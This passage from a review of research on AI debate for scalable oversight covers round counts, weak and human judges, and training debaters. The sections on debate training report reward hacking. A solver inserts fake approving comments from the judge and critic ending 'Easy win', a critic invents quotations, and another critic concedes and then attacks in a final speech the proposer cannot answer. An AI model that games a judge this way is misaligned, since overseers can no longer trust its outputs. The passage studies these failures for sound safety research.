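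*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found a benefit up to the third round. Its debates were about whether a model had given an unsafe response, and the outcome measure was κ, which is agreement with the correct labels after allowing for chance:

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.722 |

The first round accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The whole system ran on one model, Qwen3-14B, so these figures don't show how many rounds a judge needs when the debaters are more capable.

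### Judges who can see the whole problem

Finding quotations for a judge is simpler than explaining a difficult problem, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a text. In five others, including school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth used images that everyone could see.

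Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The debates again had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. The four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Kenton and colleagues show the accuracies in charts and tested whether a judge did better after a debate than when answering alone:

| Judge | Text hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
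| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image tasks, where Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge, debate made no clear difference (p = 0.11). When the judge could see everything, debate clearly helped only one judge, GPT-3.5. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline. On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it was simply given the text.

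Cutting debates from three rounds to one, which removed two rounds of criticism and defence, had no significant effect. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so a one-round debate contained no replies, as in the first NYU experiment of 2022. The test could have missed a small effect, because with 128 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about four percentage points. Pooling the five tasks in which nothing was hidden reduces it to just under two.

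The judge's mistakes suggest why more rounds might not help. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater correctly pointed out the flaw. A further round would have repeated an objection that had not corrected the judge's error.

The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited the wrong answer, much as in OpenAI's iceberg debate. More rounds could help in those six only if the honest debater used them to establish what the question meant.

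### One objection from a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), one model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. Neither model has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong. Both then give two rounds of speeches with a fixed length limit, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

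The paper covers 976 problems from programming competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require finding the rule behind a set of coloured grids. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same project, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics. They measured the verdicts by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for correct solutions and another for incorrect solutions, then averages the two scores. A perfect judge scores 1.

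| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
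| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the later speeches. The full debate scored higher in four rows and lower in the other four, and the average difference is less than half a percentage point. In the three code and puzzle pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time.

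This test differs from cutting three simultaneous rounds to one because the critic has already read the solution. Even the short version therefore contains a specific objection, such as an input that makes a program fail. The result suggests that one informed objection helps a judge but the argument that follows it does not.

The critic's freedom to agree may explain part of this. A reader who had worked on adversarial debate objected in the comments that the format was a "scaffolded grader", and wanted to see a test in which the debaters compete. Replies could matter more in that setting, because a critic who has to win may raise a misleading objection that the proposer then needs a turn to answer. Replies may also matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, extra turns were more useful when the researchers weakened the judge.

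### What a judge needs before debate helps

On code and puzzles, debate produced macro-F1 scores 14 to 16 points higher than consultancy in three of the five pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and benefited greatly from debate, while OpenAI's smaller open-weight gpt-oss model solved 59% of the programming problems and showed no clear benefit.

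*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies two conditions instead. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. In the three successful pairings, judges who gave the right verdict had checked the solution themselves in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. For gpt-oss the share was 31%, down from 82% in consultancy. The conditions fit all five pairings, but five are too few to establish a rule. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairings, so their effects can't be separated.

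Even with checking, the judge still depends on the critic. When the critic was wrong about a programming problem, the judge from the stronger Qwen pairing was right only 47% of the time, compared with 88% when the critic was right. Critics are probably wrong more often on hard problems, which would account for part of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict. If judges mostly adopt the critic's opening position, that would help explain why later speeches rarely change the outcome.

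Debate also helps less when the judge is better. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that played the debaters raised the consultancy score on code from 0.69 to 0.81, while the debate score stayed near 0.84. This cut the advantage of debate from 14 points to about three. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt reduced the advantage to seven points.

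The choice of measure also makes a large difference. The same reader pointed out that macro-F1 penalises a judge who approves nearly everything, as judges tend to do in consultancy. Suppose half the solutions are correct and judges guess at random. A judge who approves half of them gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 and one who approves 90% gets about 0.40, although both are right half the time.

Elasky and colleagues checked this for the stronger Qwen pairing on code and found that approval rates alone would explain about one of the 14 points. They also reported that debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. For the stronger Qwen pairing on mathematics, a gain of more than 15 points in macro-F1 corresponds to only 2.5 points in accuracy.

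The mathematics results also depend on what debate is compared with. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by about six points of macro-F1, but a judge who saw only the solution did as well as one who saw the full debate. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected the resulting errors. Debate was clearly better than showing the solution alone in only four of the eight rows.

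The weakest judges may find debate hard because the debaters are in conflict. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two expert models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative format, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but they fit the earlier finding that Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate. A consensus can still mislead a judge when both experts make the same mistake.

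### Discussion until the models agree

When models instead discuss a question among themselves and settle it by majority vote or consensus, as in many of the systems that Tillmann (2025) describes in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, gains from extra rounds often level off quickly. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, used four rounds because accuracy and agreement had largely stopped rising by then in a pilot. A pair of models in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reached its best accuracy, 79.7%, after a single round. In these systems the models that argue also decide, so none has to keep defending a wrong answer, and no less informed judge has to work out whom to believe. Accuracy levels off when the models stop changing their answers in ways that help, either because they have found the truth or because they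 have followed one another. Xu and colleagues found that a strong model had less influence when it spoke after two weaker ones. The number of rounds a group needs to settle on an answer therefore doesn't show how many a judge needs to choose between two debaters who will never agree.

### Model judges as stand-ins for people

Debates with model judges are cheap to run, but the results may not apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, tested human and model judges on the same kind of debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, or 600 words in total. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

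The human experiments had 507 participants in five conditions, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject. The model judges in this table had no such belief added to their instructions:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
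| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In consultancy, human accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts after a debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The human result is encouraging but modest. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate alone, and that 38 of them were right before it and 53 after. With so few people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could be due to chance. The debate group happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its improvement may be a return towards the average.

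People and models also started with very different knowledge. Most of the model judges already knew the facts, so they could learn little from the debates but could still be talked out of a correct answer. Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving models true or false beliefs in their instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 began with false beliefs, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, it was instructed both to answer authentically from that perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

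Other models responded differently to the same treatment. Averaged over true and false beliefs, GPT-4o improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, which looks more like the human result. A researcher who used only one model as a stand-in for people could conclude that debate helps them, does nothing or harms them, depending on the model.

The same caution applies to the number of rounds. Carro and colleagues used three rounds for all their human judges, and Khan and colleagues varied the rounds only for model judges. Those models often favoured longer arguments and were overconfident, whereas the human judges were underconfident. Of the 16 human judges surveyed, none said they usually made up their mind after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

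## The number of rounds when debaters are trained to win

A format that helps a judge choose between untrained debaters may fail once persuading that judge earns them a reward.

Suppose a judge nearly always believes a debater who writes in capital letters. If untrained debaters do this in one debate out of a hundred, it lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point, and researchers may never notice. But training reinforces whatever wins, so trained debaters may write in capitals all the time. This is an example of judge hacking, where debaters win more often by exploiting a judge's weaknesses without giving more accurate answers.

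Training also changes which outcome matters. With untrained debaters, researchers usually measured how often the judge was right. In training, the judge's verdicts are only a means of producing a better model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, proposes keeping only the first debater's opening answer in deployment and discarding the critic and all later turns. An extra turn is then worth having if training with it improves that opening answer. Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches hardly changed a judge's verdicts on untrained debaters. Because training has a different aim, they did not conclude that rebuttals would be useless there.

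### From one speech each to two

Anthropic described some of the first training runs in a 2023 update by Ansh Radhakrishnan. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading comprehension set that New York University used, and the judge couldn't see the stories. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one statement without seeing the other's, so a debate had one round and no replies. Earlier attempts at longer debates had run into trouble because the models didn't engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough.

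Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. In some runs, the judge also learned to predict the right answer from the two statements. On 500 questions not used in training, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%.

The figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement came mainly from training the judge. When Anthropic plotted accuracy against the debaters' skill, it found no strong effect. The experiment therefore showed that models could learn to win debates, but it did not show that better debaters make a judge more accurate.

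NYU's Alignment Research Group also limited its first training runs to one speech per side. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained debaters on two-round debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In each round, both debaters wrote a speech at the same time, and they read each other's first speech before writing the second. The debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on earlier human verdicts so that its confidence would match its accuracy.

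To find out which speeches win, the researchers had one debater write two versions of each of its speeches, which produced four versions of the debate by the end of the second round. An opening speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the two debates that followed from it, and the model learned to prefer the higher-scoring version.

After the debaters were trained to win, the judge was right four percentage points more often on 433 questions, although they were not rewarded for its accuracy. Training a consultant produced no similar improvement. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant seemed to quote less than before, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

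The second round doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging over models from different stages of training:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, judged separately | 72% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

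Only the debaters could reply to each other, and they did just two points better than two consultants judged together. This small difference may not be due to the replies, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. The researchers also trained a separate model for debates with one speech per side, and the judge was just as accurate on those debates.

An example from the paper suggests why. The question is why a family is travelling together. In the second round, each debater accuses the other of misreading a quotation, then repeats their own interpretation. A judge who can't read the story has little way of telling which accusation is fair.

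### Formats A, AB and ABA

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, compares debates of different lengths during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model earns a reward when another model approves of its answer. In the debates, Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution.

| Format | Turns | Rounds | What the judge reads |
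|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ½ | Alice's solution |
| AB | 2 | 1 | The solution and Bob's critique |
| ABA | 3 | 1½ | The solution, the critique and Alice's rebuttal |

Training repeats these steps:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. In AB and ABA, Bob reads the solution and writes a critique, also after private reasoning. In ABA, Alice then replies.
3. The judge reads the visible text and decides whether Alice's original final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
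4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes are for Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. An algorithm adjusts the debaters' model to make successful text more likely. The judge never changes.

Both debaters are the same model with different instructions. To find out how much a turn contributed, the program picks one turn at random, generates several versions of it, and continues each to a verdict. Only the chosen turn counts for training, so about half of the training examples improve Alice's solution in the two-turn debate (AB), compared with a third in the three-turn debate (ABA). Even when the extra turn helps the judge, it leaves less training for Alice's solution, which is the answer developers want to keep.

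The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary school students. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 67% of the test problems on its own. The debaters' model, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

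To measure the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for incorrect answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The measure is useful because a judge who approves nearly everything can still have high accuracy when most answers are correct. If 75 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts everything except one incorrect answer, its accuracy is 76%, but its coefficient is 0.17. The researchers counted a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

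### Training without a critic

With only Alice and the judge, the reward kept rising while the judge became less reliable. Alice's accuracy rose, peaked, and then fell. With Bob's critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table also includes a model whose reward came from the correct answers:

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
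|---|---|
| A | 72.6% |
| AB | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

AB recovered 45% of the difference between A and training on the correct answers, but this is a small gain of two points. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that AB really has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Performance after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because finding the best moment to stop requires the correct answers, and a developer who had them could train on them directly. A developer who trains for too long loses much less with AB, so its practical advantage is greater than its lead of two percentage points at the peak.

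The hacking under format A was obvious. Alice began to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns that letter 8 is done and wonders in what order the secretary will type the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 was still to come and would be typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible orders.

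But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the other letters are finished. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. Alice's solution instead goes on to imagine Bob finding no flaws and a judge calling the logic clean. That passage ends with "Easy win," and the real judge accepted the answer.

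### A weaker judge and a third turn

In preliminary tests with the same judge, ABA did no better than AB. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone. With this weaker judge, each extra turn helped. The judge stayed reliable longest with ABA, then AB, then A, and Alice's accuracy on new problems followed the same order.

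The weakened judge with ABA was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with AB, whose accuracy peaked at 74.7%. It was less reliable from the start but deteriorated at about the same rate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* shows the weakened judge's results only as curves, so the exact differences are not available.

The transcripts suggest why the judge's strength matters. In one AB debate with the standard judge, Alice correctly found the two values of *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. Bob objected that she had mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through the algebra, saw that the objection was wrong, and ruled for Alice without needing her to reply.

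The weakened judge was easy to fool in AB. Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to claim falsely that she had misread the problem. A judge who doesn't check such claims needs Alice to deny them, which she can do only in ABA.

Her replies, though, were not well argued and were full of bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had in AB, and Alice's opening solutions were better. The researchers considered this tentative evidence in favour of extra turns, but admitted that the later turns weren't what they had hoped for.

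### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob has an advantage because he reads Alice's solution before he writes. She has to prepare for every possible objection, while he needs only one that works on the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

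The researchers therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. Alice's opening solution had no such limit. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words Bob was more aggressive and sometimes dominated. One drawback of the limits is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

One version of Bob's instructions said that his main duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, just like a Bob told to make the strongest case against Alice, because both were rewarded only when Alice lost.

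To test whether Bob could do better, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for classifying her solutions correctly, which he learned to do. But when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob may therefore know that a solution is wrong and still struggle to persuade this judge, which would limit how much adding turns could help.

A smaller experiment, from July 2026, shows how a critic may use a second speech. It used Qwen3-30B-A3B for the debaters and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, on the harder problems from a standard mathematics test. Debates had either two turns, a solution and a critique, or four turns, which added a rebuttal and a final speech by the critic.

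The proposer's accuracy rose during training in both formats. With the weaker judge, the final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on the correct answers. But in the four-turn format, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to use the extra round to hack the judge in a new way. It first said that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, the same decline was slower and less extreme.

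The solutions could improve while the judge got worse because the training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of the solutions are correct, its verdicts are right just 52.5% of the time, but correct solutions still receive twice as much reward on average as incorrect ones, so the training still moves the proposer toward correct solutions.

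This result is less secure than the August one. It rests on charts from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also points out that the debaters' model could already solve most of these problems. The July team had limited its model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, which left the model more to learn.

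Alice speaks last in ABA, while the critic always spoke last in the July debates. Neither team varied who spoke last while keeping the number of turns the same, so some of the apparent effect of an extra turn may come from who speaks last. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the debaters wrote their final speeches simultaneously, so neither spoke last.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites both results and calls debate training promising. It describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge and recommends using several judges rather than one.

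### Choosing the best of many answers

Training runs are expensive, and their results depend on many technical settings. Arcadia Alignment therefore tried a substitute called best-of-*N*, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes *N* answers, and researchers keep the one the judge rates highest. As *N* grows, the chosen answer increasingly reflects the judge's preferences, including its mistakes.

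For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering "yes" or "no", and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. They could then choose stronger solutions, stronger critiques or both, and check whether the winning solution was correct. The 28 questions in the main experiment were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean.

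Without a critique, choosing the solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy on the programming problems, because the selection overfitted to the judge's errors. Adding a critique reduced this overfitting on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. On the puzzles, choosing by the judge's preferences raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critique.

A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. To check whether the gains came only from the additional text, the researchers let the proposer think for longer instead of debating. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but longer thinking helped more on Lean proofs.

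The researchers found no measurable difference in accuracy between using an ordinary critic and using one whose critiques they had selected to hurt the solution most. This is only weak evidence that an adversarial critic is unnecessary, because the sample was small and the estimates became noisier as the selection got stricter. The questions may also have been too easy for a better critic to matter.

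On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped, usually by finding an input that made the program fail. One problem was to find how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had guessed a formula that fits the example in the question. A weak critic tested the formula on two arms of length one, made a mistake, and concluded that its answer of 6 was right. A stronger critic used the same case and said that the correct answer was 4, which completely convinced the judge.

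Both critiques were wrong. The first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average, so the answer is 5. The stronger critique showed the judge an input on which the formula fails, but its calculation was faulty, so the judge reached the correct verdict without a sound argument for it.

A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The "fixed critic" in this study is therefore better than it sounds, because the judge has seen many of its critiques of each solution.

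In the August training study's preliminary runs, by contrast, a fixed critic, one that didn't learn alongside Alice, gave results no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-*N* can choose only among answers the model would already give, while training can gradually teach it new tricks that a fixed critic never learns to expose.

Training can also teach a model a trick on one question that it then uses on another, which best-of-*N* cannot do. When the August team used only a fifth of its problems, the model's ability to please the judge transferred to new problems better than its ability to solve them. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to exploit the same judge error on any question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. For this reason, Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training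 runs.

### Rebuttal without recursion

Arcadia Alignment summarises its findings as "deeper debates are more robust to judge hacking", where "deeper" means having more turns. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. None of the training studies did this, and none recorded the depth or branching of its arguments.

| Study | Longest format | Last speaker | What later turns did |
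|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 round | Both at once | No later turns |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 2 rounds | Both at once | Answered the opening speeches |
| July 2026 experiment | 2 rounds | Critic | Rebuttal and final criticism |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | 1½ rounds | Alice | Rebuttal |
| Arcadia Alignment | 1½ rounds | Proposer | Rebuttal |

Anthropic chose this deliberately. Its plan for debate had no explicit tree and didn't require the judge to focus on a single point of disagreement. Anthropic expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions very laborious to settle and others perhaps impossible.

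Two of the studies built trees of possible debates. When Arcadia Alignment generates 50 critiques of a solution, each branch is something different the critic might say, rather than a claim on which the solution depends. Similarly, the four debates that Arnesen and colleagues produced for each question differed only in how one side worded its case.

A critique can still narrow the argument informally. In AB, Bob's instructions are to find the single error that changes the final answer, so a good critique moves from the whole solution to one of its steps, which is a depth of one. The rebuttal in ABA defends the same step without breaking it down further. Arcadia's critic could raise up to three flaws, and the proposer had to answer them one by one, so those debates could have more branches but didn't have to go deeper.

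One of the published ABA debates shows the difference. The problem gives *y* = ¾*x* and *xʸ* = *yˣ*, and asks for a number derived from *x* + *y*. Alice solved it correctly, using the derivative of (ln *t*)/*t* to show that two different numbers can satisfy the second equation. Bob told the judge to look closely at that derivative but didn't identify an error. Alice replied that her calculation was standard and correct, and the weakened judge ruled in her favour.

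Under OpenAI's rules, the next round could have been about the derivative alone. Alice would have had to support it with smaller steps, and the judge would have ruled only on whichever step Bob disputed. In ABA, the judge had to rule on the final answer, which didn't require the derivative.

This difference makes the judge's task harder. If Bob proves that one of Alice's steps is false, her final answer may still be right by luck, in which case she should win. The judge may therefore have to solve the whole problem even after Bob has found the mistake. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only has to check one small claim.

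The August team also tried a setup closer to factored cognition, without a critic. It told Alice to write her solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting distracted the model from the mathematics. Since one judge still read all the steps and gave a single verdict on the answer, the result is little evidence about debates in which the judge rules on one step.

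Guan and Hou's 2026 experiment did require a trained debater to split claims into subclaims, but its small models barely learned. Arcadia Alignment next wants to look for formats that reward splitting a problem into simpler claims. Its current method would make this expensive, because every extra turn multiplies the number of possible debates. Three turns took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. Adding a fourth turn with 20 alternatives would raise that to more than a million calls and about $10,000 at the same rate.

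Ordinary training avoids this growth because it doesn't explore every alternative at every turn. The July experiment cost about $250 for 100 training steps with four-turn debates. Training with a few levels of recursion may therefore be affordable, at least for models of that size.
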